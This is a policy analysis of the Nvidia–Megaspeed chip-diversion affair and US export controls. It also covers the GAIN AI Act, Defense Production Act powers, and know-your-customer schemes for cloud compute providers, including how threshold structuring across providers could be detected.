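Stanciuc describes the gap differently, saying that Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and that the count was 50,000 too low. That would be a failure in Nvidia's records, which is separate from being unable to find chips it knew had been sold, because a vendor won't know to look for chips missing from its records.

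Nvidia said in mid-November 2025 that its visits had confirmed the chips were where they should be. A month later, after checking more warehouses, it said it had identified "substantially" all of them. It hasn't said how many it found in those warehouses, though Jensen Huang later claimed that Nvidia had "counted every one". If "substantially" meant 95%, about 6,800 chips would still be unaccounted for.

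Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them denied holding any of Megaspeed's hardware, Stanciuc reports. Nvidia would not discuss the discrepancy with Bloomberg. The two denials undermine the audit as evidence that the chips stayed out of China, though they don't show that the chips went there.

If the chips were in storage, Megaspeed was earning no rent from them, although 50,000 chips would have cost about $1.7 billion at the average value of the imports. Huang told the senators that machines often stayed in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone set them up. Yet in April he had said that Nvidia might pass over a customer whose data centre wasn't ready. Either Nvidia didn't apply this readiness check to buyers who went through server makers, or Megaspeed passed it without having room for its chips.

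### Imports after the ban

Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025 and has kept the ban in place. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia also says the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send parts and replacement components to Megaspeed. Bloomberg found Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025.

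A shipment of that size is unlikely to have been replacement parts. A server maker may have sold machines it already had in stock, or delivered an order placed before June. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Megaspeed's own records include an $804 million order for GB300 systems from a supplier linked to Inspur. The amounts are close enough that the order and the shipment may be the same purchase. Nvidia could then have kept to its own ban while its chips continued to reach Megaspeed.

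That November, Nvidia also told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed, and the government had said no. This could be true even though Nvidia had voluntarily banned Megaspeed five months earlier, but it would have led most readers to believe that Megaspeed was still a customer. Megaspeed remained an official Nvidia cloud partner in November 2026, 17 months after the ban, so Nvidia was publicly endorsing a company it refused to supply.

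### The contracts Reuters found

On 1 December 2026, Reuters reported on internal Megaspeed records from 2024 and 2025 that covered deals worth about $13.3 billion. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) includes Reuters' list of the deals.

Some of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore unit. One is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both amended an existing agreement under which Apex would rent computing power rather than buy the machines, according to InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026).

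The $13.3 billion combines hardware orders with deposits, loans and data-centre projects, and includes about $300 million in agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, so it does not measure Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. According to Vedomosti's *Reuters* (2026), Reuters could not establish how many of the deals the parties carried out, who used the equipment or whether the companies had the necessary export licences. The records do not show that any hardware reached China.

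They are better evidence of whom Megaspeed expected to serve. A vendor that asked to see the company's main customer contracts in 2024 or 2025 could have learned that a unit of Alibaba was behind billions of dollars of its business. Renting Alibaba chips located outside China was generally legal then, so Nvidia would not have had to refuse the sale.

Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls and has categorically denied smuggling. Alice Huang left the company in August 2025. US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing calls the allegation groundless, and nobody has publicly proved it.

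### The trade listing

On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on its Entity List, the US trade blacklist. American suppliers now need a licence to sell to them, which the department will presumably refuse. The department also listed Apex. Alibaba disputes this and says Apex never broke US export rules.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argued that the listing would do almost nothing because Commerce had left out "Footnote 4", a designation that extends a listing to goods made abroad with American technology. Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says another US rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, so the omission would matter mainly for less powerful products.

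The delay is harder to defend. The department had been investigating since 2024 and added no company to the list between October 2025 and that day. Investigators sometimes have good reason not to alert a suspect, but Reuters had reported in June that the Trump administration was holding back more than 100 listings to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*.

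Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised both the Commerce Department and Nvidia. He asked whether Nvidia knew its client and had made a robust effort to avoid selling to shell companies.

### Huang's conflict of interest

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company spun off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023, became a large buyer of Nvidia's chips in Southeast Asia. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that it had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's products and that US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Nvidia said it had looked into Megaspeed and found no evidence that chips had been diverted.

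Jensen Huang said that Teter imposed the sales ban and that he himself learned of it "sometime later". WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that his testimony also made clear that the affair continued after he knew of the ban. Nothing he said shows that he obtained chips for Megaspeed or gave Alice Huang confidential information, and he denies giving her any. But because he hadn't disclosed the relationship, the directors had no reason to check whether it affected Nvidia's treatment of Megaspeed.

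The board reinstated him on 23 November, days after its chair, Harvey Jones, said it did not intend to. President Trump called into the board's meeting and later said "I convinced them", according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*. Huang denies that the president pressured the board. Nvidia said the directors were satisfied with his candour and, after hearing from senior government officials, saw no national security risk.

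The board reinstated Huang while a committee of independent directors was still investigating whether foreign intelligence had targeted him. The president's support also complicates outside supervision, because he oversees both the Commerce and Justice departments.

House Democrats also want to know what influence Nvidia had on the Commerce Department's Megaspeed inquiry. In late summer 2025, after Nvidia had banned Megaspeed, Teter called Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of chip export controls, to ask whether his bureau had played a part in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive. Calling a regulator is not in itself improper. The Justice Department later took over the investigation.

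### A new committee and a search for a compliance chief

On 17 November, while Huang was out of office, Nvidia set up a board committee to oversee national security policy, export compliance and trade risk. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs it, and the other members are Stephen Neal and John Dabiri. It is to meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts. The company's national security and trade compliance teams were to report to the committee directly, as well as to the interim chief executive.

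Nvidia also began looking for a chief compliance officer. When it announced the post on 23 November, the officer was to report to the board's governance committee. A week later, the officer was instead to report to Huang and the full board, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Jensen Huang, raising governance concerns*. A chief security officer and the head of a new intelligence team would also report to Huang.

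Adrian Balfour of the advisory firm Envorso called a double reporting line normal, but said the real test was who could hire and fire the officer and set the officer's pay. Nvidia has not said who will have those powers. Singh's *Nvidia is hiring compliance team as Huang prepares to face US lawmakers* quotes John Busenbark, a management professor at Notre Dame, who expected the role to be "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive". In the Megaspeed case, the officer's most delicate task would have been questioning a customer with a personal connection to the chief executive.

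Nvidia is also making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States and will continue its visits after shipment. The new intelligence team will assess the security risks of products, services and customers. These measures could have exposed parts of the Megaspeed problem earlier. But the software requirement does not cover American neoclouds, and the announcement does not extend it to server makers or resellers.

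### What Huang and Teter told Congress

Huang first appeared on 1 December, when leaders of two House committees questioned him under oath for nearly 12 hours behind closed doors. He could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, why it stopped selling to the company, or what checks it had made on Megaspeed and Alice Huang, according to a committee summary cited in *Key takeaways from Huang's congressional testimony* (Ozimek, 2026). He had thought Megaspeed had "good operations".

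He also said that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. That is a low standard, because a company that makes few checks will rarely find reason to believe this. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of "willful blindness". The ban on Megaspeed is evidence against the strongest version of that accusation, because Nvidia did inspect some shipments and act on what it found.

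Teter testified the next day. Lawmakers said Huang had portrayed him as the person responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it. When neither the chief executive nor the general counsel accepts responsibility for deciding whether a buyer is safe to supply, an outsider can't tell who is responsible, even if the company has divided the work among several people.

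On 3 December, Huang told a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In November 2025 he had told Bloomberg that there was "no diversion". He said the smuggling happened among "our customers' customers' customer" and that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed.

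Senator Elizabeth Warren told Jensen Huang that he had lied to the public and to investors. Huang replied that his statements had been truthful because Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Yet by his own account, Nvidia had already banned the company for obstructing inspections, which gave him reason to be less certain in public even though it didn't prove smuggling.

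The inquiry is likely to continue. Senators called for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, demanded that Nvidia preserve its records. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Huang had told House members he regularly deleted messages, including exchanges with the president, but would now keep them. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, planned more hearings after his party took control of Congress in January.

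### Who could have questioned the sales

Several bodies had the power to ask about Megaspeed, but most of them acted late:

| Body | What it could do | Main steps known so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's management | Inspect sites, refuse orders, end partner status | Inspections, then a sales ban in June 2025 |
| Nvidia's board | Demand reports on risky customers, discipline the chief executive | Investigation of Huang and a new committee, November 2026 |
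| Commerce Department | Demand sales records, require licences | Inquiry from 2024, records request in May 2025, listing in November 2026 |
| Justice Department | Investigate and prosecute crimes | Took over the investigation after Teter's call in 2025 |
| Congress | Question executives under oath, change the law | Testimony in December 2026 |

Nvidia had the first chance to act, because it could examine Megaspeed before making it a partner. The Commerce Department was the first outside body with both the power and a known reason to ask questions, and it had begun asking by 2024. By Nvidia's account, the department later said there was no need to cut Megaspeed off. Nvidia's management then banned Megaspeed 17 months before the government restricted it. Nvidia did not wait for a regulator to force it to act, but few people knew about the ban, and it did not keep Nvidia's chips from Megaspeed.

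The new controls concern the legality and security of sales. The board committee's published duties do not cover the order in which Nvidia serves its customers. The statement closest to allocation in the November announcements is that Nvidia has always supported "first and best access" for customers in the United States and allied countries. That principle could favour an American developer over a Malaysian one, but it wouldn't help Nvidia choose between two American developers.

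The checks will still affect who gets computing power. A poor risk assessment could lead Nvidia to refuse a customer altogether, which is worse than a low place in the queue. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has also advised neoclouds to limit Chinese clients to 49% of their business, so its compliance advice already covers companies that rent chips from its customers.

After Megaspeed, Nvidia's staff have more reason to fear approving a bad customer than rejecting a good one. Their caution is most likely to hurt small foreign cloud providers with unfamiliar owners. In its announcements, Nvidia provides for government audits of where its chips are but mentions no way for a rejected customer to see the evidence against it or to appeal.

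## When governments direct the vendor's sales

A government can override a vendor's choice of customers by banning some sales or requiring a licence for them, giving certain buyers the right to be served first, or ordering the vendor to deliver to a particular buyer. The United States relies heavily on licences for AI chips. Congress has debated giving American buyers priority, and a 1950 law allows the president to order deliveries. The argument for public direction is that officials, unlike Nvidia's sales staff, answer to legislatures and courts.

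### The export rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued a rule on renting advanced chips remotely. BIS said it wanted to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rule took effect three days later, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment.

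The main provision applies worldwide and covers foreign data centres that serve companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or any of 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to such a data centre if it knows that the centre provides those companies with more than a set amount of computing power.

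The limit is 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 758 H100s or four racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips exceed the limit. The example training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 52 years on 758 H100s, so the rule covers customers far smaller than a frontier developer.

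Cloud providers outside the United States have new duties even if they never import a chip themselves:

- They must be ready to show suppliers how they check their customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them.
- They need a licence before using chips they already have to serve restricted companies above the limit, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer.
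- If they were already serving such companies when the rule took effect, they have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue.

If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The worldwide provision exempts systems that only recommend products or content, if the exporter reports them and they include no generative model, according to The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

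A separate provision requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. A similar requirement already applied to shipments to about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country provision if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) tells data centres in allied countries that the rule does not ban American chips. But data centres that need a licence must wait for one, and BIS can refuse.

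### The halt in Southeast Asia

Nvidia, not the Commerce Department, gave the order, reported on 26 November, to stop server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Nvidia had a lot of business at stake. It booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, CNA reports, although that figure overstates sales in the region because it includes some revenue from Taiwan and China.

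The halt could also affect American developers. Firmus Grid, a neocloud backed by Nvidia, had announced two Malaysian data-centre projects for OpenAI and an agreement to rent computing power in the region to Meta, according to Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026). It is unclear how many of Firmus's machines were still waiting to ship.

Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). The Financial Times' sources could not say whether the halt was temporary. Indian Defense News, which relays agency reports, calls it temporary and cites a source who said there was a way to eventually release the shipments, but gave no date. By early December there was no public sign that Nvidia had lifted the halt.

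Most of the halt probably did no more than the rule required. From 19 November a Malaysian cloud provider needed a licence for new deliveries, and it is unlikely that many had one a week later. Two kinds of shipment could still go ahead without one:

- Shipments to companies with an American headquarters or parent were exempt from the five-country requirement.
- Shipments already on their way on 19 November could continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

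If Nvidia also stopped sales to American buyers, it went further than the five-country provision required. The reports describe a halt for whole countries and mention no exception for them, but they don't establish that Nvidia refused any American buyer. They also don't explain why Nvidia left out Brazil, which has the same licence requirement.

It is less clear whether the American exemption covers Firmus. WilmerHale describes the exemption as depending on who receives the chips, which would exclude a foreign cloud provider even if its tenant were OpenAI. The Legal 500 describes it as also covering an American "end user", and Firmus might argue that OpenAI is one. Nvidia would take a risk if it shipped chips relying on that argument before BIS had accepted it.

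### Why a seller may turn away lawful customers

American export law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, and prison for people who break the law wilfully. For example, if Nvidia illegally filled a $100 million order that left it $75 million after production costs, it could be fined up to $200 million.

If Nvidia has unsold stock, it gives up $75 million by refusing the order, so refusal makes sense only if the chance of a fine is above 37.5%. In a shortage, Nvidia can sell the chips to someone else, so even a 1% chance of the fine, with an expected cost of $2 million, is reason enough to refuse.

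The calculation leaves out damage to the company's reputation and to its relations with officials, both of which were poor in late November. It also omits the chance of permanently losing a good customer. But it shows why strict rules and a shortage together make a seller over-cautious, even towards buyers with no Chinese tenants.

Sellers have reason to be cautious, because a buyer's signed statement is weak protection. In 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Supermicro about who would end up with servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, according to Gao and Hawkins in *Malaysia to tighten controls over Nvidia chip flow on US pressure*.

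A customer that Nvidia refuses out of caution cannot appeal to BIS, because BIS has not refused anything. Officials could reduce the problem by publishing a list of approved buyers. The new rules for the United Arab Emirates include an exception for transactions involving only certain preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A place on such a list would be valuable in a shortage, and the officials who compiled it would have some of the power Nvidia has now.

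### A first claim for American buyers

In 2025, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, with support from Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill that October. To get a licence to export advanced AI chips to China or another country under an arms embargo, a company would have had to certify that:

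- American buyers had been given a right of first refusal
- it had no backlog of American orders for the same or comparable chips
- the export was not likely to delay American orders
- the foreign buyer was not getting better terms.

The backlog condition is much stricter than the right of first refusal. Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 100,000 chips to Chinese companies, and American buyers want 30,000 of them. Under a right of first refusal alone, the Americans would take their 30,000 and Nvidia could export the other 70,000. Under the backlog condition, Nvidia could export none while any American order for a comparable chip was waiting. In a long shortage this would work much like a ban, and an American company could help keep it in place by leaving an order open.

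Supporters of the act argued that American startups and universities should not have to wait while Nvidia sold scarce chips to China. Microsoft and Anthropic backed it publicly, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's cloud business had told Senate staff it supported it too. These companies also had a commercial interest, since they buy large numbers of AI chips and compete with Chinese firms.

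Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world. It argued that the act would restrict competition to solve a problem that did not exist. If the first claim is true, a right of first refusal would change little for Nvidia. Its objection to the backlog condition is stronger, because Nvidia could give every American buyer priority and still have American orders waiting. Nvidia says it supports "first and best access" for American and allied customers, which is close to the principle of the act, but it can make exceptions to its own policy.

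Congressional negotiators left the act out of the final defence law in December 2025, and it does not appear to have become law since. If Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a narrower protection for American buyers in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which set conditions for reviewing applications to export certain chips to China. One condition is that making chips for China "will not divert global foundry capacity" from similar or more advanced products for users in the United States. BIS also requires independent testing of the chips in the United States.

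Both measures protect American buyers as a group, so neither would settle which of two American developers Nvidia serves first.

### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act dates from 1950, when the United States was mobilising for the Korean War. Its first title lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before others. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. The act defines national defence broadly, including emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure.

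The Commerce Department runs the system of priority orders for most industrial goods. Orders rated DX take priority over those rated DO, and both take priority over unrated orders. Suppose Nvidia can deliver 60,000 chips in a quarter and already has unrated orders for all of them. If it accepts a rated order for 30,000 due that quarter, its other customers must share the remaining 30,000, even though they ordered first.

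A contractor can pass the rating on to its suppliers for whatever it needs to fill the order. An AI developer with a rated Pentagon contract might therefore get priority for chips through its cloud provider, but only for work under that contract. Before using the act to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without causing serious hardship.

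A rated order can also affect a supplier's other customers. In December 2020, the drug company Horizon said that Tepezza, its medicine for a serious eye disease, would run short because the drug's manufacturer had to give priority to COVID-19 vaccines under the act. The act also protects companies from liability for harm caused by obeying an order, so a customer in Horizon's position may be unable to recover its losses.

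No publicly known order under the act directs Nvidia to supply AI chips to a particular developer, though routine defence purchases of servers may have carried ratings without attracting attention. President Biden's 2023 order used the act to require reports from developers of very powerful models and owners of large computing clusters. It did not change who received chips, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

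An American order would also change who gets chips more than it would increase their supply, because Washington can direct Nvidia but cannot use the Defense Production Act to command TSMC's factories in Taiwan. A president can use the act's priority powers only while Congress keeps renewing them.

### Public direction compared with Nvidia's own choices

The four ways of choosing customers differ most in who can object:

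| Method | Reasons given | Appeal | Speed | Exposure to political favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's allocation | No duty to publish any | Complaint, or a lawsuit in limited cases | Can change at once | Indirect, when Nvidia wants something from the government |
| Export licences | Public rule, but individual decisions are largely confidential | Applicant can appeal within the Commerce Department | Often weeks or months | High, because officials judge each case |
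| GAIN AI Act | Conditions in the law, with a certificate from the exporter | Probably through the licensing process | Adds a step before export | Mostly while Congress writes the conditions |
| Defense Production Act orders | A stated defence need, but no comparison of buyers | Requests for exceptions, with an appeal if refused | Can be days | High, because the president defines the need |

Appeals against licence decisions give disappointed buyers limited protection. The exporter is usually the applicant, so a developer that planned to rent the chips may have no part in the case. American export law also exempts most licensing decisions from ordinary court review. In both respects, a developer that loses computing power because of a licence decision is in a similar position to one that Nvidia passes over.

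A government order can be the fastest way to help a particular buyer, as when the Dutch government told oil companies in 1974 to supply the petrol cooperative ABG. But an official who can move a buyer to the front of the queue within days can also do it for a friend, and displaced buyers may not learn why until the chips have gone to someone else.

### Unclear rules and lobbying

A public rule makes officials accountable only if companies can tell what it requires and who is responsible for it. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed the work on it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think-tank, said he had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Companies must therefore take their questions and applications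 to an agency that did not write the rule.

An executive at a cloud provider told the Financial Times that there was "no guidance on execution" and that no one knew how to apply for a licence. CNA describes the 90-day deadline as one for cloud providers to prove that they have no restricted users, whereas the law firms say it is for providers that have such users and want to keep them. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't define the "significant" computing power that triggers the deadline, or identify which prohibition the licence would lift.

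The rule also changes how BIS interprets older law. BIS had advised that providing computing power as a service was not subject to its export regulations. It now says that a 2023 rule already required a licence to export chips to a data centre if a company from a restricted country would use more than half of the centre's computing power. It asks companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. A cloud provider that followed the earlier advice may now have to decide whether to report conduct it believed was legal.

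BIS may not have the authority for all of this. It had supported a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests it thought it needed a new law. The bill passed the House but has not become law. Ryan Fedasiuk of the think-tank Foundation for American Innovation said the Commerce Department's lawyers had once concluded that it lacked the power to control the provision of computing, according to Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. He supports the new rule, which put thousands of companies under new restrictions, and believes the scandal over Jensen Huang's private life made officials more willing to issue it.

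Nvidia has also tried to influence the rules. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set chip allocations for many countries. Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Other companies and some foreign governments had also objected, so Nvidia may not have caused the reversal.

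In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licences. A government that earns money from the sales it licenses has a reason to approve them that is unrelated to security. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and Republican senators in Washington in December 2025, the same week that negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act. He told reporters that the act would harm the United States even more than the Diffusion Rule.

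Nvidia does not always get what it wants. The November 2026 rule, which came within days of Huang's resignation, restricted sales he had long defended. Trump then helped persuade the board to bring him back. Infostart's *Jensen Huang bőrdzsekije újra fénylik, de az Nvidia mozgástere egyre szűkül* (2026) says Vice President JD Vance also intervened, but this is weak evidence without a second source. The president's own involvement is enough to raise doubts about whether his officials can treat Nvidia like any other licence applicant.

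Government direction of chip sales is still easier to examine and challenge than Nvidia's private choices. Lawyers found the gaps in the November rule within days because BIS had published the text, and companies can ask for changes before the comment period ends. Nvidia has published no comparable text on how it ranks its customers, so a developer low in that ranking can't point to the rule it wants changed.

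## Proposals for customer checks by cloud providers

A chip vendor often cannot tell who is using a rented chip, but the cloud provider has a contract with the user, measures their use and bills them. Some researchers therefore want governments to require cloud providers to check any customer that rents enough computing power to train a frontier model. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out a detailed proposal modelled on the checks that banks make.

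### How the scheme would work

Egan and Heim addressed their proposal to the US government. It has five steps:

1. The government sets a threshold, measured in the total number of operations a customer uses. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the level of the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train.
2. Any provider with enough chips to supply that much identifies customers before they cross the threshold. It collects proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and the identity of anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it.
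3. The provider checks these details against government registers. It also asks what the computing power is for and whether the customer will sublet it, and it watches for changes in use.
4. The provider reports customers that fit a high-risk profile written by the government. Warning signs include a place on a trade blacklist, unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than current leading models need.
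5. The government can order the provider to pause or end a customer's access. The provider must also cut off a customer that reaches the threshold without completing the checks.

Most customers would never come near the threshold. Those that do usually negotiate with a provider's sales staff, so the provider knows about the order in advance. For customers whose use grows gradually, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold.

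A customer could cross the threshold without training a model of that size, because developers also run experiments before and between large training runs. Egan and Heim estimate that developers' total compute use may be two to four times what the training itself takes. A report would therefore give officials a reason to ask questions but would not prove that a frontier model exists.

### Why check rentals instead of chip sales

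Egan and Heim prefer controls on cloud access because a provider can measure how much computing power a customer rents and cut it off. A seller cannot take back a chip it has exported or control what the buyer does with it, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into one large cluster. A government that controls only sales must therefore be suspicious of even small orders. With rentals, it could let a foreign company use 500 chips and step in only if the company asked for 50,000.

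In 2023 some members of Congress wanted to ban Chinese companies from renting restricted chips. Egan and Heim argued that a complete ban would take business from American cloud companies and push Chinese developers towards suppliers that the US government could not observe.

Withdrawing access stops further training, but a customer that has already downloaded its model keeps it. The scheme also depends on the cloud provider being honest. In the Megaspeed case, the cloud provider was the suspect, so a vendor would still need to check the providers it supplies.

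### What else a cloud provider could do

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, give cloud providers four roles, of which customer checks are only a part:

| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protects models and data from theft | Adequate against opportunists, but not against expert attackers with large resources |
| Record keeping | Keeps data on customers and their use of chips | High, since providers already collect much of it for billing |
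| Verification | Confirms who the customer is, what kind of work is running and how much computing power it takes | Likely, but a provider cannot check code or training data without seeing them |
| Enforcement | Limits or ends access | High for a whole account, but not yet possible for one particular model |

To recognise a training run, a provider can look for thousands of chips working at a steady rate, with regular traffic among them and little traffic to the internet. In one set of experiments, software trained on records of this kind from more than 3,000 jobs could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that conditions in a commercial data centre vary more, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high.

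Suppose a provider screens 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are undeclared training runs, and its software classifies both kinds of job correctly 95% of the time. The software will catch nine or ten of the training runs, but it will also flag about 50 innocent jobs. Because roughly five in six flags would be false, a provider should ask a flagged customer for an explanation rather than treat the flag as grounds for cutting them off.

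### The American proposal and what became of it

In January 2021, President Trump signed an order telling the Commerce Department to write rules that would make American cloud providers verify their foreign customers. The order targeted hackers who rented American servers and abandoned them before investigators arrived. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended this plan to AI, calling for cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models, with an initial threshold of 10^26 operations.

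The department combined both orders in a proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, it would have covered foreign customers of any size, even those on a free trial. But providers would not have had to verify American customers unless a foreign owner joined the account or the customer resold the service abroad.

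Under the proposal, providers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used. They would also have had to drop foreign resellers that failed to make the same checks. The proposal left the threshold for reports on AI training to the Secretary of Commerce, who could update it by publishing a notice.

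The proposal gave customers some protection. Each provider had to plan for redress when a legitimate customer failed the identity check. The Secretary could restrict accounts linked to a foreign person or country, but only after investigating malicious cyber activity, consulting other departments and publishing the reasons.

In January 2025, Trump revoked Order 14110, which had called for the training reports and the reseller checks, but he left his own 2021 order in place. The proposed rule does not appear to have become final by early December 2026.

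Export law has filled part of the gap. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned suppliers about cloud providers that train AI models for companies with headquarters in China or another country under an arms embargo. It called such work a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The November 2026 rule then required foreign data centres to check who owns their customers. Both measures concern links to particular countries, and neither requires an American cloud provider to ask an American developer what it is training.

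The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, but the developer's cloud provider has no matching duty under the act to report the run. Heim and colleagues criticised both the act and Order 14110 for lacking practical ways to check whether developers comply, such as spot checks.

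A 2024 California bill would have required customer checks for domestic developers as well. Operators of large clusters would have had to identify any customer that bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut off that customer's access. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The state's 2025 law on frontier AI places its duties on developers rather than cluster operators.

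### A threshold in chip-hours and dollars

The size of a threshold is easier to judge in the units that cloud providers bill. This is arithmetic for 10^26 FLOP, with H100s at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier:

1. The run needs about 69 million H100-hours.
2. Spread over 100 days, it needs about 28,900 H100s.
3. Each dollar of hourly rent per chip adds $69 million to the cost.

The newer B300 cost $7.19 an hour to rent on 24 November 2026. At peak it performs about 2.25 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so the same run would take about 31 million B300-hours at the same utilisation and cost roughly $220 million. A customer renting so many chips for months would probably negotiate a discount, but any provider would recognise the order as unusual.

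### How ten accounts could avoid the threshold

Now suppose the developer opens accounts with ten providers and uses 10^25 FLOP at each. It still performs 10^26 in all, but every provider sees only a tenth of the threshold, well below the first warning at 50%. Banks know this practice as structuring. The developer could use the accounts at the same time or one after another:

| | All ten at once | One after another |
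|---|---|---|
| Chips at each provider | 2,900 H100s | 28,900 H100s |
| Time at each provider | 100 days | 10 days |
| Main difficulty | Sites must keep exchanging results | Developer must move the partly trained model nine times |
| Limit on each provider's total | Misses it | Misses it |
| Limit on chips in use at once | Misses it unless the limit is low | Can catch it |
| Shared records | Catch it if accounts can be linked | Catch it if accounts can be linked |

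Heim and colleagues recommend that providers measure the rate of use as well as the total, which would expose the second method. A customer using 28,900 H100s is on pace to reach the threshold in 100 days, even if it plans to leave after ten.

To detect the first method, providers would need to compare records. Each could submit the owners, payment sources and chip-hours of every customer above a much lower level, such as 10^24 FLOP. Combining the lists would show, for example, that one owner had ten accounts totaling 10^26 FLOP. Egan and Heim also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the others.

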